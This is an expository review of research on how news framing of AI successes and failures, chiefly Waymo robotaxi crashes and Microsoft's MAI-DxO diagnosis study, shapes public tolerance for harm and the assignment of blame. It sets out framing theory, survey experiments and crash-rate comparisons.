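# How news coverage of AI successes and failures affects what harm the public will accept

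## News frames, tolerance for harm and how each is measured

Most people learn from the news that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done a job well, made a mistake or hurt someone. Researchers in communication, psychology and political science ask whether how journalists report these events changes the public's tolerance for harm, meaning how much injury, error or unfairness people will accept from a system while still supporting its use. They also study accountability, which requires a responsible party to explain a harm and face consequences such as investigation, sanction or compensation. Most of the evidence concerns self-driving cars and the algorithms that public bodies and employers use to make decisions about people.

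A collision in California shows how much choice a writer has in framing an event. On 23 January 2026 a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Five days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. The investigators are examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school area at drop-off time.

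Journalists covered the Santa Monica crash as the story of one injury. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) is typical, and gives public trust in robotaxis as the reason the crash matters. The same crash could also be reported as part of an injury rate. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, counting crashes regardless of fault. Those figures imply about 185 Waymo injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. The Santa Monica crash is presumably among the 185. Both accounts can be accurate in every detail, but the first focuses readers on one injury and the second on how often injuries happen.

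### Frames

Communication researchers call the selection and wording that distinguish the two versions a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave what became the standard definition. A writer frames an event by picking out some aspects of it and making them more salient, that is, easier to notice, understand and remember. This promotes some mix of four things: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Omissions can matter as much as the details the writer includes.

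A headline alone can suggest what caused a crash. On 26 July 2026, a Waymo car and another car collided in the Pico-Union district of Los Angeles, and MyNewsLA reported it the next day under the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). Hours earlier, ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) had included Waymo's account, in which the other car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and ran into the robotaxi. Waymo has an obvious interest in that account, and the police were still investigating, but if it is right, MyNewsLA's headline blames the wrong car.

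Proposed remedies also vary with the frame. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that Waymo presented the January collision as evidence that its cars reduce harm, while critics called for the cars to be suspended.

Adding a few facts from the other side does not necessarily change a frame. Entman complained that journalists can follow every rule of objectivity and still leave most readers with one dominant reading, because they mistake scattered opposing facts for a rival interpretation. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* includes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, but it opens with the federal investigation and says this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. The story does not give a full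 rival interpretation. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) does, by comparing the braking with a computer model of an attentive human driver, who would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo chose that comparison, and could instead have used a driver who had already slowed down for the school.

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) separated two kinds of framing that other scholars had often mixed up. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different ways, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing stresses different facts or considerations about the same subject. For example, one reporter may treat a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. "82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers" and "18% as many injury crashes as human drivers" are equivalence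 frames, while a story that focuses on the injured child and one that focuses on the crash rate differ in emphasis.

The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.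 Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. A safety record can also be judged from different reference points. Waymo's figures are a gain of 841 crashes avoided when compared with human driving, but a loss of 185 when compared with a street with no crashes.

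The distinction helps determine whether a change of mind is a mistake. If two equivalent wordings produce different preferences, readers have responded to something arbitrary, since they all had the same information. With emphasis framing, readers have different information, and a parent who grows warier after reading about Santa Monica may be weighing a relevant fact. Druckman concluded that, isolated cases aside, citizens use frames competently. News stories about AI differ mostly in emphasis, so an effect on opinion does not by itself prove that the press has misled anyone.

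### Single events and patterns

Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) divides television news into episodic coverage, which reports single events and cases, and thematic coverage, which reports patterns, rates and policy. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic coverage to a telephoto lens and thematic coverage to a wide-angle one, and cites Iyengar's finding that most coverage of public issues was episodic.

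Episodic reports can be favourable and thematic ones unfavourable, as the robotaxi coverage shows. Waymo's post about Santa Monica is episodic and presents the car favourably. Axios describes an unfavourable pattern when it mentions a separate federal investigation into robotaxis that failed to stop for school buses. Quartz (2026) reported a favourable pattern, 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, along with analysts' caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

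Iyengar mainly studied whom viewers hold responsible for a problem. Viewers tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty when television showed a particular poor person, but placed more responsibility on society and government when it showed poverty as a general condition. Iyengar (1996) later argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on episodes therefore hides the link between a problem and what political leaders did or failed to do about it. If the same holds for AI, a stream of reports on single crashes would lead readers to blame a car or a careless pedestrian and overlook the officials who allowed the fleet onto the road.

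Iyengar's pattern may not carry over to news about AI. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, studied Dutch news about the economic crisis of 2009–2015 and found the reverse: episodic stories made people hold individual citizens *less* responsible. Episodic stories did reduce the responsibility people assigned to politicians, and thematic stories increased it, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views. With AI, it is also unclear who the "individual" is. In a robotaxi story it could be the child, the car or the company, and Iyengar's experiments on poverty offer little guidance about which one readers will hold responsible.

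### Support, trust, tolerance and blame

If a news story changes a reader's mind about AI, researchers need to specify what changed. They often use the terms "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, and none of these means tolerance for harm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) found this interchangeable use in a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. "Trust" and related words appear more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on trust.

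Support, trust, tolerance for harm and blame are separate outcomes. Support is whether a person wants the system in use, for example whether they think Waymo should be allowed to operate in Santa Monica. Trust is an expectation about performance or honesty, such as that the car will stop for a child or that the company will report it if the car does not. Tolerance for harm is how much harm a person will accept before they stop supporting the system, so a question about it has to mention harm, such as "How many injuries per million miles would be too many?" Blame is a judgment, after a particular harm, about who was at fault and how badly.

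A person can be high on one of these and low on another without contradiction. A blind commuter who depends on robotaxis may support them strongly and accept as many crashes as human drivers cause, yet distrust the company and blame it entirely for each crash. An engineer who trusts the technology may tolerate almost no injuries because he expects almost none. A taxi driver may believe that the cars are safer than he is and still want them off the road. Someone who blames the Santa Monica collision on the driver who double-parked can still think the cars should stay away from schools until NHTSA has finished investigating.

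An experiment in which a crash story lowers trust is, on its own, weak evidence of how many crashes people would accept. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, add that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. They also warn that survey results depend heavily on question wording, sample and timing. A poll taken the week after a crash may not measure the same thing as one taken six months later.

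### What the two main methods can show

A content analysis systematically codes a body of texts to measure what they contain and how often. For one such analysis, *AI as We Describe It* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 62,783 articles, press releases, videos and posts that mentioned both health and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and kept the 21,773 that were relevant. To label each item episodic or thematic, they trained a classifier on 4,500 texts already coded by hand, then tested it on 100 items from their own collection that they had coded themselves. About 80% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found about 75% of the labels that the human coders had assigned. Episodic framing was more common than thematic framing in every channel, though news outlets used thematic framing more than the other channels did, in 31.5% of items.

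A content analysis can show what the press printed and how that changed over time, but not whether anyone read it or changed their mind because of it. Entman noted early on that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because readers bring their own ideas to it. He also objected to coders who add up positive and negative statements as if a caveat in the last paragraph mattered as much as the headline. Without outside figures on how often systems fail, a content analysis also cannot show whether the press covers failures too much or too little. If coverage and public opinion become more negative together, journalists may be following their readers' opinions.

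A survey experiment directly tests whether what people read changes their answers. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text.

Experiments are less realistic than everyday news reading. Participants read a story that they might have scrolled past at home, usually once, and usually answer questions within minutes. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, got closer to ordinary viewing by showing people edited newscasts over several days, but few researchers do this. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, pointed out that virtually all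 such studies also neglect what participants had seen before they arrived. Someone who has already read twenty stories about robotaxi crashes may not react to the twenty-first. A researcher who finds no effect then cannot easily tell whether such stories have no influence or had already changed participants' views before the study.

Boukes combined the methods, linking a content analysis of the news to a panel survey of 3,270 respondents, a design that questions the same people repeatedly. This approach studies real exposure to real news, but without random assignment, because people choose what they read. All these kinds of study are much less common than polls. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% were surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media.

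### How large is an effect?

Researchers often report an experiment's result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Suppose people rate their support for robotaxis from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If readers of a crash story average 5.0 and readers of a crash-rate story average 5.7, then *d* = (5.7 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.35.

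If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, the gap between a random crash-rate reader's score and that of a random person who read about the crash also follows one, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.83. Since 0.7 / 2.83 is about 0.25, the gap is above zero about 60% of the time. The crash-rate reader is therefore more supportive in about 60% of such pairs and less supportive in about 40%, compared with 50% each if there were no effect.

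That is a small effect for predicting what any one reader thinks, but it might not be small for a vote. If everyone who scores above 5 would vote to keep the robotaxis, the same *d* of 0.35 moves the yes share from 50% to about 64%. If a yes vote requires a score above 9, the share moves only from about 2% to 5%. The effect on the vote depends on how many people were already near the cutoff. For comparison, the swing from 72% to 22% in the disease problem corresponds to a *d* of about 1.4 on the same bell-curve assumption.

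### Three views of what the news does

One view is that news makes people too strict, because vivid reports of single failures lead them to reject AI systems that would do less harm than the humans they replace. The opposite view is that news makes people too lenient, because reports of successes, many of which originate with AI companies, lead them to accept harms they would otherwise refuse and to excuse those responsible. A third view is that news has little effect on people's opinions about AI, which come mostly from other sources.

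Calling the public "too strict" or "too lenient" assumes there is a right amount of tolerance, and the three camps disagree about how to find it. The obvious standard for cars is the human crash rate, but a person might reasonably demand more safety from a company that profits from the risk than from a neighbour who drives to work. Druckman faced a similar problem when he tried to define manipulation, because he would have needed to know what people would prefer with the best available information, which nobody has observed.

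The other disagreements are easier to test. One is whether the press mostly reports AI's failures or its successes, and whether it presents them as isolated episodes or as patterns. Another is how much a single story changes tolerance for harm, as distinct from trust in AI or support for it, and whether the change lasts. A third is whether people judge a machine's failure more harshly than the same failure by a person, and a fourth is who gets the blame when a human and a machine both contributed to the harm. The last is whether coverage ever leads to an investigation, compensation or a new law, regardless of its effect on opinion.

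## The view that news of failures makes people too strict

Reporters can cover a robotaxi crash, which has a time, a place and often a video, but not a crash that the robotaxi avoided, because nobody can name the person who would have been injured. People who think news makes the public too strict argue that the resulting steady run of crash stories leads people to demand near-perfection from cars that already crash less than human drivers do, and that this delays the cars and leads to more deaths.

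### Crashes as news

*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a July 2026 essay by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, begins with a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing, and the requests came in faster than the staff could handle them. Videos of stalled robotaxis spread online, local news picked up the story and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage, with no crashes or injuries. Slotkin adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that this "did not make the news". He exaggerates a little, since local outlets do report fatal crashes, but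 few of those reports reach a wider audience.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, had already described how such coverage might affect people. Every major news organisation covered the May 2016 crash that caused the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. None of the other 40,200 US road deaths that year got the same attention. People judge a risk to be greater when examples come easily to mind and when it stirs strong emotion, so heavy and vivid coverage should make self-driving cars seem more dangerous than they are. The researchers feared that this reaction would put off customers, push politicians to impose harsh restrictions and lead juries to award damages that make the business unaffordable.

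Coverage of Waymo in 2025 and 2026 includes many examples. In August 2026 a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Few rear-end collisions get their own article, but Metzger (2026) wrote one about this collision, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In October 2025 a Waymo killed Kitkat, a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, and KQED reports an outcry and calls for tighter regulation. The New York Times published footage of the cat's death that December. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the incident in its incident monitor, under *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025).

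Some officials share Slotkin's worry. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. In July 2026 he warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported.

### How safe people say a self-driving car must be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 4,566 Americans how much safer than a human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The researchers ran three studies and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

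The first study used a nationally representative sample, with 1,745 complete answers. Half the respondents imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun offering self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the two companies had begun scoring their human drivers for safety. Everyone then moved a slider to show the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). In the self-driving group, 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. When the car was 75% or 90% safer, fewer people accepted it than accepted an equally safe human driver.

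Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Those who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded more safety from the car, and their self-rating predicted their demands better than age or gender did.

Most drivers can have fewer accidents than average, because a small number of very bad drivers raise the average. Ranking is a clearer test of overconfidence, since only half of drivers can be in the safer half. In the second study, 896 people ranked themselves against other US drivers, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. These respondents, too, demanded more from a self-driving car than from a human at all but the lowest levels of safety.

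If overconfidence causes these demands, reducing it should lower them. In the third study, with 1,925 people recruited online in May 2018, the researchers told half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. Participants who read this warning ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who didn't. They also demanded less from human drivers, but the drop in their demands on self-driving cars was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the whole study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

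These results support the claim that people hold self-driving cars to a high standard, and a higher one than human drivers. They give less support to Slotkin's explanation, which relies heavily on overconfidence. They also don't show whether news affects that standard, because the researchers did not vary what anyone had read. As evidence that it does, Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association, in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona a month before the second poll. Most Americans can only have learned of that death from the media, so news of it probably contributed to the rise, but the polls cannot show whether calmer reporting would have frightened fewer people.

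People can also lose confidence in self-driving cars without news coverage. In December 2025, Slotkin wrote in The New York Times that resistance to these cars was an ethical failure. The next month, he was riding in a Waymo when it stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there through a green light. Although he knew the safety data well, he found it hard to dismiss the feeling that the car was broken.

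### The crashes that never happened

Whether people are *too* strict depends on how safe the cars are. The most useful outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

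Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare. During those years, companies had to report any contact to the federal government, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the company reports one by one and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road.

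The number of crashes avoided follows from those two rates:

- At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced 4.06 × 50 = 203 crashes.
- Waymo's cars had 1.28 × 50 = 64.
- The difference is 139 crashes that never happened.

The estimated 139 avoided crashes could be anywhere from about 120 to 150, given the study's margin of error. The human average is also based on where people drove, which differs slightly from where Waymo did. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes and 128 avoided. On any of these figures, Waymo's cars avoided roughly two crashes for each one they had.

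The number of crashes reporters can cover is the crash rate multiplied by the mileage, so it grows as the fleet drives more miles, even if the crash rate stays the same. Waymo estimated that over 170.7 million miles through December 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 544. That implies about 119 injury crashes. Six months later the reduction was still 82%, but the total had reached about 185 over 270 million miles. The rate was about 0.7 per million miles both times, but reporters had about 66 more injury crashes to cover.

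Crashes can increase while the cars improve. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Someone who judged Waymo by the number of crash stories could easily have concluded that its cars were getting worse.

Avoided crashes sometimes make the news as a statistic. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) described the IIHS research as some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can outperform people. But Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* put the exception in its headline, although Waymo had two crashes in Austin, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

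A good safety statistic may also impress readers less than its publishers hope. The median respondent in the first of the safety-demand studies believed that accidents would fall by 66% if everyone drove as they did. Waymo's measured advantage over the average driver was 68%, so a robotaxi would seem barely safer to that respondent than their own driving.

### Would the public accept a death?

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, expects the public to be more tolerant than Slotkin fears. At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked her whether society would accept a fatal crash involving a Waymo, potentially caused by the robot, if robotaxis had cut road deaths overall. "I think that society will," she answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that society should hold companies to a high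 enough safety standard, and that Waymo plans for "when" such a crash will happen, not "whether" it will. She also said the company often slows down to fix problems, and had done so when its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

The Daily Dot reported that the "when" remark reignited a backlash and struck many people as callous. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) compared reasoning like hers to pulling a lever that kills one person to save five, and then congratulating oneself. Neither outlet measured how widely people shared these reactions.

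Events have not yet tested Mawakana's prediction. Several people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, but by early December 2026 no report appears to have attributed a death to a Waymo's own driving. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, a reporter at NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Slotkin describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo and was then killed by a hit-and-run driver. On 7 August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. FOX 4's headline, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, presented both vehicles as having struck him, while CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*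 (2026) made clear that the other car hit him first.

The closest thing to a test of Waymo itself is the collision with the child in Santa Monica, which Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) described as a preview of how people would respond to something worse. The collision led to a federal investigation and calls for a suspension, but the child's injuries were minor. Other companies' crashes are less encouraging for Mawakana. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the Uber death in 2018 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to regulators, so the injury alone may not explain why its programme closed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, agrees that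 people treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human driver, but expects that to change.

### How firm is the safety record?

Critics object that much of the evidence comes from Waymo, which chooses what to publish and which human drivers to compare itself with. Some of the company's most striking figures are also based on very few events. Through December 2025, it reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, or 35 fewer. That means about 3 crashes instead of 38, so two more would have made the reduction 87%.

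The IIHS study partly addresses this objection. Its authors do not work for Waymo, and they took the human crash figures from state records. But they relied on Waymo for its mileage and on the companies' own reports, many of them partly redacted. Still, only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

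This check isn't possible for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Slotkin calls this "a numerator with no denominator" and wants regulators to make every operator publish both figures. Until they do, the claim that self-driving cars are already safer than people can be checked only for Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey limits the claim even for Waymo to cars operating "on a limited scale".

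Two features of the comparison favour the robotaxis. First, nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues reply that this could count as a benefit if empty robotaxis do not add to traffic. Second, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to this standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe", but defend it as a measure of how people actually drive. The number of crashes a robotaxi prevents depends on whose driving it replaces, so a ride that keeps a drunk driver off the road prevents more harm than one that replaces a sober taxi driver.

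Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce only about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but if its cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of that result. By June 2026 Waymo had driven enough for about six fatal crashes at the human rate, and Slotkin, writing in July, counted two. At the human rate, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose estimates Shariff and colleagues cite, puts the distance needed for reliable comparisons in the billions of miles. For now, the case that Waymo saves lives depends mostly on its injury record, because injuries are common enough to compare.

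### Harms outside the crash rate

The crash rate does not include deaths that a robotaxi could cause by blocking an ambulance, or near misses. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* describes a car that drove through traffic against the signal while other drivers avoided it. Waymo said the light looked heavily dimmed from the turning lane. In June 2026 the company recalled the software on all its cars and suspended motorway driving after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Waymo's robotaxi problem is getting harder to ignore* that each blocked ambulance or drive into floodwater reduces public confidence in the industry, because the industry has promised to outperform people.

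The rate can also hide how badly a car responds after something goes wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, which a crash count would record as one injury.

Defenders can reply that people run red lights and block ambulances too, and that nobody films most of it. A fair comparison would need rates for both kinds of driver, which do not seem to exist. There is still a good reason to take a single robotaxi failure more seriously than a single human one. One person's mistake reveals little about other drivers, but every Waymo runs much the same software. When an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio in April 2026, the company updated the whole fleet. The report of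 that one car was therefore news about all of them. Shared software also allows Waymo to correct a fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. (Whether people wrongly extend their distrust to *other* companies' algorithms is a separate question.)

### Bystanders and the cost of delay

Robotaxi passengers choose to get in, but the child in Santa Monica had no such choice, and neither do the pedestrians and cyclists who share streets with these cars. Shariff and colleagues asked people when they would *ride*, so their results are weak evidence of how much danger people will accept from cars carrying somebody else. The usual reply is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and may have the most to gain from robotaxis. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This reply is strong if the objection is about risk,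 but weaker if it is about who imposes the risk and who is responsible for it. Slotkin himself says that after a machine's error there is often no one person to blame or forgive.

A city that is strict about robotaxis could still save lives by redesigning streets and lowering speed limits. Slotkin credits these measures with eliminating pedestrian and cyclist deaths in Oslo and Helsinki in 2019.

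The argument about delay has the highest stakes and the least direct evidence. Shariff and colleagues cite another RAND estimate, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Saving almost all of those lives would require a fleet far larger than today's. So far, Waymo's cars cannot have prevented many more than about six fatal crashes, the number human drivers would have had in their place.

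It is also unclear how much bad publicity has slowed the spread of self-driving cars. In the first half of 2026, while the Santa Monica investigation was open, Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles, twice the total IIHS studied for 2021 to 2024. The fleet might have grown faster with more favorable coverage. But Slotkin concedes that in several cities some of the loudest opposition comes from fear of losing driving jobs. He does not regard that fear as a misperception, and changing how journalists report crashes would not remove it.

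## The view that news of successes makes people too lenient

Successes in medicine and many other fields are easier to report than a crash that a robotaxi avoided. An AI system outscores experts on a test, for example, and the company that built it announces the result. Critics who think such news makes people too lenient argue that reporters repeat the company's account, treat a test score as proof of how the system performs in real use, present progress as unstoppable and write as if the machine acted alone. Readers then, they say, see harm as a necessary part of progress and lose sight of the companies behind the systems.

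### How praise might become tolerance

Suppose a newspaper reader learns that an AI system diagnosed patients better than doctors did in a test. A year later, a hospital using the system sends home a woman with an undetected cancer. The reader may assume that a doctor would probably have missed it too, although that follows only if the system does as well with the hospital's patients as it did in the test. If he also believes that every hospital will eventually adopt such systems, he will see little point in asking this one to stop. And if the next headline is "AI misses cancer", he may not ask who sold the system, who bought it or what either of them checked first. He continues to support the system despite the harm, and nobody is held responsible for it.

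Different critics defend different parts of this chain. Critics of AI hype focus on inflated beliefs about what AI can do, and many blame anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they had human abilities. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) review these arguments before testing them in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the chatbot perceives things. Other critics warn that inflated beliefs influence decisions to use AI for serious tasks, such as police facial recognition. But the critics also expect hype to make people fear for their jobs, and people who fear AI because it sounds capable may not be lenient towards it.

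The argument about unstoppable progress comes from press critics. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (2026), Andy Lee Roth objects to stories that present AI as a race between companies or countries. He argues that they draw attention away from how the technology will affect the public, and leave most people as bystanders who can only start using AI or fall behind. His main example is the coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Roth prefers journalism professor Jay Rosen's rule that reporters should highlight "not the odds, but the stakes". The leniency view adds that readers who see no alternative to a technology will put up with the harm it does.

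Scholars have worried that the companies behind AI drop out of view. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio warn that debates about AI risk can mistake a machine's autonomy for that of the people who cause the harm, so they want people to think of an AI system as including the humans involved as well as the software. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) cite this argument in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, for which they analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that even people who work on AI struggle to decide who is responsible for its effects on society, one of four main difficulties that the professionals used frames to deal with. Newspaper readers presumably find this no easier, but interviews with professionals cannot show how much harm the public will accept.

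### Microsoft's diagnosis test

On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, software that makes a language model work like a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier Microsoft paper on the same cases, describes the procedure. MAI-DxO or a physician chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to make a final diagnosis. A separate language model takes the place of the patient and the laboratory, providing case information on request.

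MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, a Ukrainian article that appears to translate a TechCrunch report, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and that none took part. A lone generalist may still be the right comparison for someone who cannot get to a specialist. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between the demand for medical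 expertise and its supply. The study supports the claim that the software beats lone generalists at working through simulated cases, but it cannot show whether patients would get better care.

Much of the credit also belongs to OpenAI. Syzov reports that its GPT-5 model scored 78.9% on the complex cases with a short prompt and none of Microsoft's software. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from about $8,400. It added about 15 points with the newer GPT-5.5, but it did not clearly improve either model's accuracy on the emergency cases.

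Reuters' story, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026), begins by describing a tool that "diagnoses patients step by step, as doctors do". Lapid reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet, and that a hospital study comes next. But she never states plainly that the patients were simulated, and she does not mention the absence of specialists. Everyone she quotes works for Microsoft. One of them, King, dismisses the multiple-choice exams in earlier studies as "not real-world", and a reader could easily conclude that this study was done under real-world conditions.

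Headlines left out more. The headline of Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Fox Business, 2026) is careful, but the browser tab title, "Microsoft AI tool diagnoses complex cases twice as well as doctors", omits "Microsoft says" and "generalist". The headline of *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) continues with "Than Real Doctors", and readers learn about the simulations only in the line below.

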